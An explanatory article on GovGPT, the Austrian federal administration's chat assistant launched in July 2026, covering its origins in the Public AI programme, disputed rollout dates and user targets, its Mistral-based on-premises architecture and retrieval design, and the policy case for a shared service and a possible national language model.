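# GovGPT: Austria's AI assistant for federal employees

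## The launch in July 2026 and what led to it

GovGPT is a chat assistant for the employees of Austria's federal administration. They can ask it questions in ordinary language, have it draft texts or summarize long documents, and upload their own files to a library and ask questions about them. The government began the rollout on 20 July 2026 as part of Public AI, its programme for shared AI services in the administration. The assistant runs on servers of the state's own computing company and for now uses large language models from the French firm Mistral AI. These models are programs trained on large amounts of text, and they produce an answer by predicting it piece by piece.

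Alexander Pröll, the state secretary responsible for digitalisation, presented the tool twice that Monday, at a morning press briefing and at a staff meeting in the Federal Chancellery. At the staff meeting, the second in a series called "Gemeinsam gestalten" (roughly, "shaping things together"), employees asked questions about the tool and put forward their own requirements. In that day's press release, APA-OTS's *Pröll* (2026), his office described GovGPT as the first application inside the administration to come out of Public AI, and as a controlled alternative to public chatbots. New users get a list of frequent questions, a how-to booklet and help with wording their requests, and the federal government's training academy offers courses.

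Austrian ministries, companies and associations send out press releases through APA-OTS, and the sender alone is responsible for the content. Most public information about the launch comes from such releases, so the dates and figures below are largely the government's own.

### The Chancellery, the state secretary and the computing centre

Austria's federal government, nine provinces and some two thousand municipalities each employ their own staff. GovGPT is a federal tool, and much of the confusion over how many people are to get it is about who counts as a federal employee.

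The Federal Chancellery (Bundeskanzleramt) is Chancellor Christian Stocker's department and also coordinates digital policy across the ministries. A state secretary is a junior member of the government who works in such a department but does not head a ministry. Pröll, of the conservative People's Party (ÖVP), is responsible for digitalisation, the constitution, the public service, coordination within the government and the fight against antisemitism. He is therefore in charge of both the government's IT strategy and its policy towards its own staff, and he has spoken about GovGPT in both roles.

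The Federal Computing Centre (Bundesrechenzentrum, BRZ) is a state-owned company that builds and runs most of the IT for the federal administration, with the ministries as its customers. GovGPT appears to have grown out of the company's own "KI-Portal". In the June 2026 issue of BRZ's magazine, *read_it* (2026), the editor wrote that an adapted version of the portal would reach the customers' employees under the name GovGPT. A project description at Austria's research funding agency, FFG (2026), credits the Chancellery with initiating GovGPT. The two accounts are compatible, since the Chancellery wanted an assistant for the whole administration and the BRZ had a portal to start from.

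The Chancellery wanted a shared service, an IT service that one body builds and several ministries use. The alternative is for each ministry to buy or develop its own chatbot.

### Thirteen months of preparation

In June 2025, the cabinet adopted a further development of the Digital Austria Act as the whole government's digital strategy. A more concrete step followed on 12 November 2025 with a cabinet paper on digital sovereignty, a state's ability to choose, control and replace the technology it depends on. Under the seventh of the twelve points in Bundeskanzleramt's *Maßnahmen zur Stärkung der digitalen Souveränität der österreichischen Verwaltung* (2025), the BRZ was to set up a service for large language models on its cloud platform and offer it to the public administration as a shared service. The ministers named the electronic file, the system in which federal offices keep their case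 files, as one later use, but did not mention a chat assistant.

The BRZ calls the result LLM as a Service. It is a central installation of language models that different government applications can call, so ministries do not have to set up their own. According to Pröll, it had been running since the start of 2026. That is about seven weeks after the cabinet paper, which is very fast for government IT and suggests that the BRZ had begun the work well before the paper was written.

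The programme got its name in March 2026. On 18 and 19 March, the leaders of all the ministries met at the Haus der Digitalisierung in Tulln, a town on the Danube near Vienna, for what the government called a "KI-Konklave" (AI conclave). They agreed on a common roadmap. Digital Austria's *Ergebnispapier des KI-Konklaves 2026* (2026), the paper setting out the results, lists GovGPT first among the projects, as the central point of access to general-purpose AI applications in the federal administration. Employees were to reach it through the federal service portal. The leaders planned general functions and a "PRO" set with quality assurance for administrative work, with rules on who may use what. Their first principle was "Shared-Service-First". A group of the ministries' chief digital officers was to review the roadmap regularly and report on status, risks and next steps.

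Unlike GovGPT, other ideas from Tulln, including meeting transcription and subsidy management, went onto a separate list of ideas whose funding was still undecided.

On the second day of the meeting, 19 March, the government also issued the cabinet paper that established the programme, Bundeskanzleramt's *Public AI Initiative zur Modernisierung der Verwaltung* (2026). Stocker, Vice-Chancellor Andreas Babler and Minister Beate Meinl-Reisinger signed it, giving it the backing of all three coalition parties. The case for a shared service rests on a survey across the ministries, which found that the most general uses (free chat, summaries, translation, building a knowledge base from one's own documents) hardly differ from one ministry to the next. The ministers therefore saw little sense in thirteen departments each paying for their own service.

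The name GovGPT does not appear in the cabinet paper, although three of those four uses match what Pröll launched in July. The ministers bound their own departments only loosely, which mattered more for what came later. They urged all ministries to use the common infrastructure but set no deadline for switching. Ministries that had already bought or developed their own AI systems were to keep using them where the rules on thrifty budgeting called for it and the systems met the legal and security requirements. They were to move to the shared infrastructure only in the course of the systems' normal life cycle. The ministers also made allowance for specialised military applications. They gave Pröll the job of coordinating, which carries less power than the authority to give orders. The staged rollout in the summer fits this arrangement, since each department joins when it is ready.

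Accounts differ on whether the Tulln meeting led to the cabinet paper or followed from it. The participants in Tulln wrote that they were building on a framework the government had already created. The BRZ, which dates the meeting to the end of March, wrote that the ministries agreed on the roadmap there and the cabinet then adopted it. The Tulln and cabinet papers date from the same two days and largely repeat each other, so officials presumably prepared them together.

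Before GovGPT, federal employees could already use an older AI assistant, KI-SUN, which answers questions about training materials, guidelines and internal rules. The state secretary's office said in a release of 11 September 2026 that about 180,000 federal employees have had access to it since December 2024 (APA-OTS, *Pröll*, 2026). The office also counts KI-SUN as part of the Public AI programme, so GovGPT is the programme's "first" internal application only among tools that the government launched after the programme began.

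### May or July?

The official statements differ on when the rollout started. On 3 June 2026, in a speech on digital sovereignty, Pröll told the Federal Council, the upper house of the Austrian parliament, that the rollout of GovGPT had been under way since May (Pröll, 2026). Five days later, the BRZ's magazine still referred to GovGPT in the future tense. On 23 June, in a speech for the Day of the Public Service, Pröll promised the tool for July, according to his office's summary, *Pröll zum Tag des Öffentlichen Dienstes* (APA-OTS, 2026). On 20 July, his office announced that he had started the rollout that day.

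The most likely explanation is a pilot phase. According to APA-OTS, pilot users were already active in all ministries by the time of the launch, so they must have received access earlier, and May would fit. But neither Pröll nor the BRZ seems to have said this publicly or disclosed the number of pilot users. In his June speech, Pröll was presenting the first of the half-yearly progress reports that the cabinet had promised parliament in November, and he told members that they would get verifiable progress, not announcements. By that standard, "rollout" was too strong a word for a trial.

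On 23 June, Pröll's office wrote that GovGPT would go to all federal employees in July. The schedule that APA-OTS distributed four weeks later gave July dates only for the Chancellery and two ministries. Chancellery staff were to receive the tool in steps between 20 and 23 July. The Ministry of Finance would begin a staggered rollout on 21 July, and the ministry responsible for labour, social affairs, health, care and consumer protection would follow on 28 July. Pröll's office said only that steps were in preparation for August at the Ministry of Innovation, Mobility and Infrastructure and the Ministry of Education. The remaining ministries had no date. Talks about later use were under way with other federal organisations, the provinces and the municipalities.

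### 180,000 or 250,000?

The sources also differ on how many people are supposed to get GovGPT. The press release gives the goal as supporting more than 180,000 federal employees. The Austrian news agency APA, reporting on the morning's press briefing, wrote that about 250,000 public employees were to have the support of GovGPT by the end of the year. News.at published the APA text as *Neue KI-Anwendung soll Verwaltung unterstützen* (2026). The daily Kurier ran the same text as *KI in Verwaltung* (2026), but its subheading said that "up to" 250,000 people were to have access.

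Nobody has publicly explained the gap of some 70,000 people. The two targets can be compared with other official staffing figures, including the federal staffing plan for 2026, in which the Bundeskanzleramt counts posts rather than people.

| Number | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 146,032 | Posts for federal employees in the federal administration, 2026 | Bundeskanzleramt |
| about 180,000 | Federal employees with access to the older assistant KI-SUN | APA-OTS, 11 September |
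| more than 180,000 | Federal employees whom the government wants to support with secure AI applications | APA-OTS, 20 July |
| about 250,000 | Public employees whom GovGPT is to support by the end of 2026 | News.at, 20 July |
| about 375,000 | All public employees in Austria | APA-OTS, 23 June |

The figure of 180,000 is evidently the government's usual estimate of the federal workforce. It is higher than the number of posts, perhaps in part because part-time employees can share a post. The figure of 250,000 matches neither the federal workforce nor the public service as a whole. It may include people in other federal organisations, the provinces and the municipalities, with whom talks were under way. The term "public employees" is broad enough to cover them. If so, the target depended on partners who had not yet agreed, and it would have been very ambitious for the end of the same year.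 Someone may also have misspoken at the briefing, or a journalist may have misheard. The agency did not attribute the 250,000 figure to a named speaker, and the press release with the lower figure went out about two hours after the first agency reports.

The targets also differ in what they cover. The 250,000 in the press reports refers to GovGPT and has a deadline, while the 180,000 in the press release refers to "secure AI applications" in general and has no deadline. On a strict reading, the government could claim to have met the press release's target already, because KI-SUN has been open to about 180,000 people since 2024. That target is therefore of little use for judging GovGPT's progress. The 250,000 target would be useful, but no official document supports it.

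### How far the rollout had got

The programme won two prizes in September, first place in one category of a German-language e-government competition (APA-OTS's *Pröll* (2026)) and the Austrian eAward (APA-OTS). Both prizes were for Public AI and LLM as a Service, and neither measured GovGPT's effects.

The most recent count of people with access comes from APA-OTS's *Pröll* (2026), a release by the state secretary's office dated 26 September 2026. The office wrote that GovGPT was available to around 20,000 federal employees and that further ministries would follow step by step, but it did not name the ministries that already had it. They presumably include the three departments with fixed dates in July, but it is unclear whether the two that planned to start in August did so on time. APA-OTS reported in early September that all 13 federal departments back the Public AI programme, but this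 does not mean that all of them have given their staff GovGPT.

Twenty thousand people is about 11 percent of the federal workforce of 180,000, and 8 percent of the 250,000 in the press reports. The government reached that number 68 days after the launch, an average of roughly 300 people a day, or somewhat fewer if the 20,000 include the pilot users from before July. To reach 180,000 by the end of December, it would have had to add about 1,700 people a day from then on, or about 2,400 a day to reach 250,000.

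These rates are more plausible than they look, because ministries differ greatly in size and one large department can add thousands of users in a day once its IT staff and management have agreed. The KI-SUN figure also shows that the administration can open an AI tool to its entire workforce. Still, the rollout was supposed to reach all federal employees in July and had reached only about one in nine by late September. The higher target for the end of the year looked unattainable unless several of the largest employers joined in the autumn.

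As of early December 2026, neither a newer figure nor a list of the ministries now using GovGPT appears to be public. The phrase "by the end of 2026" in the release of 26 September refers to the AI functions in the electronic file, a separate application. Pröll's next major appearance on the subject was a speech on 19 November about a national AI strategy. Heute's *Neuer KI-Plan für Österreich* (2026) highlighted 1,000 free workshops for the public and a plan to write a new state objective into the constitution. The second half-yearly report on digital sovereignty would be a better place to look for a number. The government sent the first one to parliament at the end of May, so the second would be due around the end of November.

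GovGPT is available to 20,000 people, but the government has apparently not disclosed how many of them have opened it, how many use it every week, or what kind of work they use it for.

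## How GovGPT works

When a federal employee types a request into GovGPT, the text goes to LLM as a Service, the BRZ's shared installation of language models, where a Mistral model produces the reply. The BRZ and Pröll's office have described this system only briefly, and no technical diagram of it appears to be public.

*Wissenschaftliche Vorbereitung eines LLMs für die öffentliche Verwaltung* (Krenn, Moser and colleagues, 2026), a study funded by the Ministry of Innovation, Mobility and Infrastructure, examines what Austria would need for a federal language model. It proposes a reference architecture, a general plan of the parts such a system should have, and counts GovGPT and LLM as a Service as the start of the first phase. The plan is a good guide to how systems of this kind usually work, but it does not describe how the BRZ set up GovGPT.

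### From the screen to the model and back

Federal employees reach GovGPT through the federal service portal, for example to draft a polite letter telling a citizen that an application lacks a document. Under the Tulln plan that Digital Austria published, access to functions depends on permissions, so the system has to identify the user. In the reference architecture, a separate layer checks the user's role and determines which models, documents and tools that role can use.

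Employees type into an adapted version of the BRZ's own KI-Portal. An interface like this normally sends the model each new message together with standing instructions, the text of any attached file and the earlier messages in the conversation. The earlier messages are needed because a language model keeps no memory from one request to the next. If an employee writes "make it shorter", the model can shorten the first draft only because the interface sends that draft again with the new request.

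The interface passes all this to LLM as a Service. The June issue of BRZ's magazine, *Technologie am Radar* (2026), describes it as a shared service on BRZ-PaaS, the company's container platform. A container packages a program with everything it needs to run. The platform can start more copies of a container when many people are working at once and replace any that crash. The installation is also multi-tenant, meaning several customers use the same system while their data stay separate.

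The model first breaks the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses all the tokens so far to calculate a probability for each possible next token, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation, so a 300-token letter takes about 300 rounds. The model doesn't check a register to see whether the application really lacks a document, and it produces wrong dates by the same process as correct ones. In the launch release on APA-OTS, Pröll's office accordingly wrote that staff must check the results and put them in context. The finished text returns through LLM as a Service to the interface, where employees can also give feedback.

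A Chancellery official presented a platform much like this one eight months before the launch. Denner (2025), in *Künstliche Intelligenz in der österreichischen Verwaltung*, placed applications in the top layer, a choice of open-source and proprietary models in the middle, and hardware at the bottom, either on the state's own premises or in a private cloud. The design was based on a one-month survey in which federal offices submitted 60 ideas and existing solutions, 37 of them for processing text. Denner concluded that one central platform could cover a large part of them. His slides also list an "Austrian GovGPT" for the federal and provincial administrations, so the name was in use a week before the cabinet adopted its paper on digital sovereignty.

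GovGPT runs on LLM as a Service, an installation it shares with other applications. On its technology poster of April, BRZ (2026) wrote that the service runs entirely on-premises and that the AI functions in the electronic file, the training assistant KI-SUN and some general AI tools all use it. More applications are likely to follow because, under the March cabinet paper published by Digital Austria, ministries should prefer a connection to LLM as a Service whenever they develop or buy AI software.

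### What the BRZ encrypts, logs and keeps

According to BRZ, sensitive data stay exclusively in its own data centre. The company encrypts the data in transit and in storage and keeps comprehensive audit logs.

Encryption protects requests from eavesdroppers on the way to the data centre and protects stored files if someone steals a disk. It normally doesn't cover text while the language model is processing it, because the model needs readable text. During processing, protection depends on who can access the servers, so ministries have to rely on the BRZ's administrators and access rules. Audit logs are partly a check on those administrators.

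An audit log usually records who used a system, when, and for what. In its description, the BRZ does not say whether its logs also contain the text of requests, how long it keeps them, or who may look at them. This matters because a log with the full text would be a second copy of everything that staff type into GovGPT. Some public operators are more specific, such as the German university RWTH Aachen, which states in *Available Models* that it never saves or logs the content of prompts sent to the models on its own computers. The BRZ could not promise the same for all of GovGPT, because the library of uploaded documents has to be stored, but it could say what happens to ordinary chats.

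The government promises that nobody will pass the data on to third parties or use them for training. Neither promise includes a deletion date, so the BRZ could keep chat histories for years without breaking either one.

The promise not to train on employees' chats is technically easy to keep. A model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) do not change when it answers a request. To train on the chats, someone would have to collect them and start a separate process. Uploading a confidential memo therefore does not add it to the model, and the model will not repeat it to another ministry later. A mistake in the access rights could still expose the memo itself.

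The promise may later need more precise wording, because Krenn and colleagues propose a third phase in which the administration adapts existing models with its own specialised data, such as administrative instructions. Training on published guidelines would be compatible with what Pröll's office wrote in July, but training on employees' requests or uploads would not.

### A French model on Austrian servers

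Kurier reported from the launch briefing that Mistral gets no access to the administration's data. Requests to a public chatbot always go to the company that offers it, but a trained model is essentially a very large file of weights, and an operator with a copy can run it without any connection to the model's maker. The operator loads the file into the memory of its graphics processors (GPUs, chips that do many calculations in parallel), and a serving program feeds in the tokens and returns the results.

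Having the model file does not by itself make the system secure. Krenn and colleagues consider strictly local operation possible if the chosen model can run locally and the operator fixes weaknesses in its own IT and blocks attacks on the model as far as it can. Remote maintenance, or a program that sends usage data to its manufacturer, could let data leave the data centre. The BRZ has to prevent this even though Mistral's servers are not involved.

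The size of the model determines much of the hardware it needs. Each weight usually takes up two bytes, so a model with 7 billion weights needs about 14 gigabytes of GPU memory. Storing the weights at four bits each reduces this to some 5 or 6 gigabytes, by the study's estimate, but usually lowers quality somewhat. A model with 70 billion weights needs about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, more than the 80 gigabytes on one of the large data-centre cards that the study uses as examples. For regular operation of models in this class, the study recommends a cluster of four to eight such cards. Every running conversation takes up further memory.

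It is unclear which of these cases applies to GovGPT, because neither the launch release nor Kurier's report gives the Mistral model's name, version, size or licence. The study lists Mistral and Mixtral, two of the company's model families, among its examples of models with open licences that an operator can run locally. But Mistral has also reserved some models for paying customers, so the BRZ's licence terms can't be inferred from the company's name alone. The BRZ's poster refers to "European models" in the plural, so LLM as a Service may offer several Mistral models of different sizes, or it may include another supplier's models that GovGPT does not use.

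Under an open licence, anyone with the weights can run the model but cannot tell from them which texts it was trained on. Krenn and colleagues point out that open weights alone do not give full control over the training data. Pröll told the Federal Council in June that the AI infrastructure was entirely in Austrian hands, according to the council's minutes (Bundesrat, 2026). That fairly describes the servers and the data on them, but not the model or the chips.

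### Why the BRZ can replace the model

Kurier also reported that the BRZ could replace the provider in future. A standard interface between the application and the model makes this possible. The application sends each request to a fixed address in a fixed format, typically with the name of a model, the messages so far and a few settings such as the maximum length of the answer. The reply also has a fixed format. If administrators put a different model behind that address, the employee's screen stays the same, and in the best case they only have to change a name in the configuration.

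In the reference architecture, a gateway sits between all applications and all models, so no application depends directly on one model. The gateway sends each request to a suitable model and counts tokens for billing. It also filters out attacks such as prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in a document to change the model's behaviour. The study's guiding principle is that models can be replaced while the platform stays stable.

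The best evidence that the BRZ works this way is KI-SUN, which can switch between language models at any time, depending on the task and the security needs, according to the BRZ's *SAP-Personalmanagement mit KI inside* (2026). KI-SUN runs on the same installation as GovGPT, so the claim about GovGPT is quite credible. CityLAB Berlin advertises a similar design for BärGPT, an assistant for public administration that it says can work with any language model and run in a government-owned data centre.

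Switching models would still take work. Instructions that one model follows well may produce worse results with another, and a new model may write longer answers, handle Austrian legal German less well or make different mistakes. For this reason, Krenn and colleagues want testing throughout a system's life, including after every model update. The new model also has to fit on the BRZ's GPUs. The technical switch might take a day, but responsible testing for tens of thousands of users would probably take at least several weeks.

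### Chat, summaries and libraries

GovGPT's three functions differ mainly in the text that reaches the model along with the employee's question.

In free chat, the model receives only the conversation. Pröll's office recommends free chat for drafts, ideas and first analyses. It suits tasks such as rewording a letter, where the conversation contains everything the model needs. It is a poor way to find the current amount of a fee, because the model's training has a cutoff date and probably didn't include ministries' internal rules. The launch release does not mention a web search that could fill these gaps.

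For a summary, the model gets the document itself. The document can go in whole if it fits in the model's context window, the maximum amount of text the model can process at once. Software often splits a longer document into parts, has the model summarize each part and then has it summarize the summaries. Each round loses detail. For example, the model may leave out an exception on page 140 that looks minor within its own part but changes the meaning of a rule on page 12. The launch release includes neither GovGPT's method nor its maximum file size.

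Employees can group several documents into a personal knowledge library and ask questions about them. Someone who handles travel expenses might upload the relevant circulars and ask which receipts a colleague has to submit. KI-SUN works similarly, but specialists prepared its content, some 7,000 pages from about 170 documents. In GovGPT, employees choose the documents themselves, so they also have to keep them current. If a library contains both the 2023 and the 2026 version of a guideline, an answer may come from the wrong one.

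The launch release does not mention the quality-assured "PRO" functions that the ministries planned in Tulln. They were probably not ready in July, and staff got only the three general functions.

### How retrieval works

A library can hold more text than a model can process at once. The common solution is to find the passages that fit a question and give them to the model with the question. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

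When someone uploads a document, software first splits the text into passages, often of a few hundred tokens each. The simplest method cuts after a fixed number of tokens, even in the middle of a paragraph, which can separate a rule from its exception. Krenn and colleagues call splitting one of the two most important factors in the quality of such a system. They found that for administrative documents, methods that follow the structure or meaning of the text work clearly better than fixed lengths.

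The other main component is the embedding model, a smaller model that the system needs for indexing. It turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the passage's meaning. Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors, even if they have no words in common. The system stores the vectors in a database together with the passages.

When an employee asks a question, the same embedding model turns the question into a vector as well, and the system looks for the passages whose vectors are closest. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between the question vector q and the passage vector p:

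similarity = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the question "When does the application period end?" has the vector (3, 4), a passage stating that applicants must submit their forms by 30 September has (4, 3), and a passage on canteen prices has (4, −3). All three vectors have length 5. The question's similarity to the first passage is (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 0.96, and its similarity to the canteen passage is (3×4 − 4×3) / (5×5) = 0. The system therefore ranks the passage on submitting forms first, even though that passage doesn't contain the words "period" or "end".

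Many systems add a keyword search, which is better at finding file numbers and section numbers. Some also use a reranker, another model that compares each of the best candidates with the question and reorders them.

Finally, the system sends the highest-ranking passages and the question to the language model, usually with an instruction to answer from these passages and name the source. The employee can then look up the text the answer is based on. According to the study, retrieval can reduce invented answers, but only if the sources are reliable, the search finds the right passages, access rights work and the answer keeps to the sources.

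### A worked example with 200 pages

This example uses illustrative numbers, not GovGPT's settings. A 200-page document with 500 tokens per page has 100,000 tokens, which can be split into 200 passages of 500 tokens each. If the system retrieves the best five passages, the language model receives 2,500 tokens, or 2.5 percent of the text, and answers without using the rest.

This method works well for a question like "What is the deadline?" The answer is probably in one passage, and the wording of the question should help the system find it. The system only has to rank that passage in the top five. The employee gets an answer quickly and can check it against a single page.

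"List every exception" is a much harder request. If the document contains twelve exceptions in twelve different passages, the five passages the model receives can include at most five of them, so at least seven are missing however good the search is. The model cannot detect the gap because it never received the other passages. It may well present the five as a complete list, and an employee who does not know the document will not notice the omission.

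Retrieving more passages helps, but less than one might expect. If the system now retrieves 30 passages and each relevant passage has a 90 percent chance of being among them, the deadline question, which needs one passage, succeeds in 90 percent of cases. The complete list needs all twelve, and the probability of retrieving them is 0.9 to the power of 12, or about 28 percent, if the chances are independent. Exceptions are also hard to search for because drafters express them in many ways ("does not apply to", "unless", "subject to section 9"), and some of these phrases barely resemble the question.

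The same weakness affects questions about how many cases there are, or whether a contract contains any clause on a certain point. If the model reports that it found nothing, the search may have missed the relevant passage. For such tasks it is safer to have the model process the whole document, at once or in parts. Many current models can take 100,000 tokens in one request, so a single document of this size may not need retrieval. Processing the whole document takes more computing time, however, and a library with dozens of such documents would still be too large for one request.

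GovGPT's libraries probably use retrieval, since BRZ built KI-SUN with it and CityLAB Berlin describes an embedding model and retrieval for the file search in BärGPT. However, there appears to be no public documentation that confirms this. The launch release states only that employees can bundle documents and query them, which would also fit a system that passes whole files to the model. It also doesn't mention whether answers from a library name their sources. BRZ evidently knows how to build this feature, since it is developing an assistant for parliamentary questions that shows the sources, with any quotations, next to each draft answer.

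### What is still missing

The only capacity figures from the BRZ concern a different application. Its *Der ELAK wird intelligent* (2026) states that the AI functions in the electronic file can analyse 50 files at the same time and process 1,000 pages a minute. These figures cannot be applied to GovGPT, because "process" could mean indexing pages, which takes much less computation than running them all through a language model, and it is unclear how the applications share the hardware. The study recommends that public bodies run a load test with realistic documents, requests and user numbers before they buy hardware. If the BRZ did this for GovGPT, the results do not seem to be public.

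The launch statements and the BRZ's descriptions of LLM as a Service leave out several other details that would help outsiders judge the tool:

| Missing detail | What it would help to judge |
|---|---|
| Exact Mistral model and version | Quality in German, and how much text fits into one request |
| Licence | Whether the BRZ may adapt the model and keep running it without a contract |
| Number and type of GPUs | How many people can work at once, and which larger models would fit |
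| Software behind the interface | Who maintains it, and which known security flaws could affect it |
| File limits and search method for libraries | Which questions a library can answer completely |
| Content of the logs and time limits for deletion | Who could later read what an employee typed |

Some of this may be in the FAQ and the how-to booklet that employees receive. Keeping parts of the security setup secret would be understandable, but it is hard to see why the model's name should be secret. RWTH Aachen publishes a regularly updated list of the models it runs.

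## The government's case and the alternatives

The government argues that the administration will soon lose many employees, that all ministries need the same basic AI functions, and that staff need a controlled alternative to public chatbots. Its critics mostly accept that the administration will use AI, but disagree more about who should build the tools and who should check whether they work.

### Retirements and unfilled posts

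At the launch briefing, Pröll said that 44 percent of public employees would retire within thirteen years, Kurier reported. To consolidate the budget, the government also plans to refill only every second post.

Suppose an office has 100 employees today, 44 of them retire over the next thirteen years and the ministry replaces 22. The office then has 78 people to do the work of 100, so each must do 28 percent more, an increase of about 1.9 percent a year. For the federal workforce of about 180,000, the same calculation gives nearly 40,000 fewer people. This is a rough guide, because the savings rule may not last thirteen years or cover every occupation.

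The 44 percent retirement figure is high, but most of it is ordinary turnover. If everyone worked for 40 years and ages were evenly spread, about a third of the staff would retire in any thirteen-year period. The administration shrinks because of the decision to leave half of the posts empty, which a later government could reverse.

A shortage of qualified applicants would be harder to reverse, because a bigger budget won't fill posts if ministries can't find suitable people. *Digitale Transformation der öffentlichen Verwaltung in Österreich* (Allhutter, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) cites this shortage, alongside the retirements, as a reason for Public AI. Researchers at the Austrian Academy of Sciences' Institute of Technology Assessment wrote the study for parliament.

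The administration also faces rising demands for documentation, transparency and legal certainty, the ministers wrote in the March cabinet paper (Bundeskanzleramt), giving the Freedom of Information Act as an example. They hope that AI will take over routine work and preserve knowledge that would otherwise be lost when employees retire. GovGPT's personal libraries could help preserve that knowledge, but only if employees can pass them on to their successors.

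In the launch release on APA-OTS, Pröll said that AI should take routine work off people in the administration, not replace them. Two days later, Heute's *Start für KI-Beamte in Ämtern* (2026) opened with the savings rule and presented GovGPT as the first AI help for officials. The two messages are compatible, since the government can shrink the administration without dismissing anyone by not replacing people who leave. But the argument then requires GovGPT to save staff a lot of time, not just be pleasant to use.

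### One tool for all ministries

The ministries' own survey showed that they want much the same things from a general assistant. Whoever offers one has to build the interface, test the model, assess the data protection risks and fix security flaws. Much of this costs about the same for 500 users as for 50,000. A small ministry's own graphics processors would also sit idle for much of the day.

Pröll calls the alternative "Insellösungen" (isolated solutions), a term he used again in a September release on APA-OTS. The jury of the e-government competition that Public AI won that month apparently agreed with him. According to the government's account on APA-OTS, the jury praised the plan to bring shared services to all levels of the administration.

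The Academy's study offers better support, though it is otherwise quite critical. In November 2025, Allhutter and colleagues held an online workshop with 25 officials from parliament's administration, the Chancellery, the ministries and some provinces, including chief digital officers and heads of IT departments. The participants said that a lack of cooperation leads to isolated solutions and double funding of similar projects. They also said that departments interpret data security differently under the same laws, and they wanted a common data protection assessment. A common assessment is much easier with a single GovGPT than with thirteen separate chatbots.

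The same officials had also seen departments agree on a common tool and then not use it. In their experience, projects went badly when managers started them and only later brought in the staff who do the work. The ministers promised in March to involve the staff representatives and consider employees' needs. It is unclear how far they did so for GovGPT. Employees presented requirements at the launch meeting, when the tool was already finished, but the pilot users may have influenced it earlier.

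If GovGPT handles a certain kind of document badly, it does so in every ministry that uses it. This is a good reason to test it more thoroughly than a single ministry would test its own chatbot, but not necessarily a reason to build thirteen separate chatbots.

### Public chatbots at work

Officials at the November workshop named "Schatten-KI" (shadow AI), employees' use of AI services that their employer does not provide, without telling anyone, as an important reason for in-house tools. For example, an official might paste a citizen's complaint into a private chatbot account to summarize it, and the ministry would lose control of the text without knowing it.

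A ban would be hard to enforce because a ministry can block websites on office computers but not on its employees' own phones. The government instead offers a similar tool that staff may use openly. Allhutter and colleagues consider this aim sensible, and they interpret the BRZ's KI-Portal, from which GovGPT grew, as having the same aim.

They give no figure for how many employees secretly use public chatbots, and it is unclear whether anyone has measured this in the Austrian administration. The argument holds even if the number is low, since a single confidential file entered into one can do considerable damage. But without a figure from before the launch, the government will have trouble showing that GovGPT reduced such use. It could still run an anonymous survey in a ministry that has not yet joined and repeat it some months after the ministry gets the tool.

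Telling employees that they have an approved tool is only part of the solution, because staff who get clearly better answers from a public chatbot may keep using it, whatever the rules are.

Allhutter and colleagues also object on political grounds that if the administration introduces AI because staff will use it anyway, people may start to treat its use as inevitable. That leaves less room for democratic debate about where the administration should use AI at all. The objection is fair, because the argument from shadow AI can justify offering a safe chatbot but doesn't show whether a particular task needs one.

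### The study on a federal language model

Krenn and colleagues have the most detailed plan for going beyond GovGPT. Their study, Bundes-LLM (federal LLM), was a research contract that ran from 1 October 2025 to 30 April 2026. The Austrian Society for Cybernetic Studies led it, with the Software Competence Center Hagenberg as its partner. The researchers surveyed the ministries and the Chancellery about their use of language models and combined the answers with current research. FFG, the funding agency, summarizes the results in its project entry, *Bundes-LLM* (2026).

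Their first recommendation is to use several language models, large and small, because an authority's tasks differ a lot. For example, a small, cheap model may be good enough to sort incoming mail by topic, while comparing two long legal texts may need a large one. The researchers warn against a "monoculture", and their reference architecture allows different models. The ministers also expect LLM as a Service to offer further models when needed, so the two sides disagree less than it first appears.

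Their second recommendation is continuous testing, because models change and so do the texts and questions that a system receives. The gradual change in these inputs is known as data drift. An assistant that gave good answers about a subsidy in spring may give bad ones in autumn because parliament has changed the law, even if the software is the same. The tests should also cover speed, operating costs, security and ethical requirements such as human oversight.

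The third recommendation is that public bodies and private partners cooperate. Running such systems requires the ministries' specialist knowledge, AI research, prototype development, and round-the-clock operation with user support. The researchers doubt that Austria can make good use of its limited expertise unless these groups work together. They have an interest in this recommendation because organisations like theirs would be natural partners, but the argument is plausible for a country of Austria's size.

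### From shared infrastructure to a new model

The plan has four phases. In the first, which began with GovGPT and LLM as a Service, the administration creates the technical and organisational basis for using existing models safely in larger systems. It starts with this phase because it brings useful results soonest.

The second phase would partly overlap with the first. The ministries, the BRZ and researchers would use experience with the first applications to work out how to extend the shared system in an orderly way, without changing the models.

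In the third phase, the administration would change existing models where connecting them to its documents is not enough. One method is fine-tuning, which continues a finished model's training with specialised texts. The researchers suggest low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them. If W is one table of weights in the model, the adapted table is

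W′ = W + B × A

where B and A are two much smaller tables. Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, they contain only 65,536 numbers together, about 0.4 percent as many. Training these takes much less memory than training all of W, and an authority could keep one correction for tax law and another for social law.

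The other method is knowledge distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns to imitate the answers of a large "teacher" model. The student usually can't do everything the teacher can, but it is cheaper to run and fits on local machines. The researchers also describe a combination, in which the administration first adapts a teacher with LoRA, then distils it into a student and, if necessary, adapts the student again.

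Austria would train a model from scratch only in the fourth phase. According to the summary on the funding agency's page, a national model takes at least two years to develop. A project that had started when the study ended would therefore deliver its first model in spring 2028 at the earliest. It would also need large amounts of data, storage, computing power, energy and skilled staff. The state would then have to keep paying to maintain the model and retrain it regularly so that its knowledge stays current. If other organisations also use the model, someone has to run a data centre and possibly a billing system for them.

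The researchers are more open to training small models from scratch. This can make sense for a field whose technical language hardly occurs in ordinary training data, for a model that has to run on a very small device such as a sensor, or for strictly confidential data that must never come into contact with someone else's model, even through fine-tuning. None of these cases applies to a general office assistant.

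The official term "Bundessprachmodell" (federal language model) can be confusing. In March, the ministers put it above their description of LLM as a Service, which runs other companies' models. Austria's own model would come only in the fourth phase.

### What a national model would solve

The best argument for a national model is control over its training. Allhutter and colleagues point out that training shapes the cultural, political and ethical leanings of the texts a model produces. An authority that downloads a finished model gets those leanings with it.

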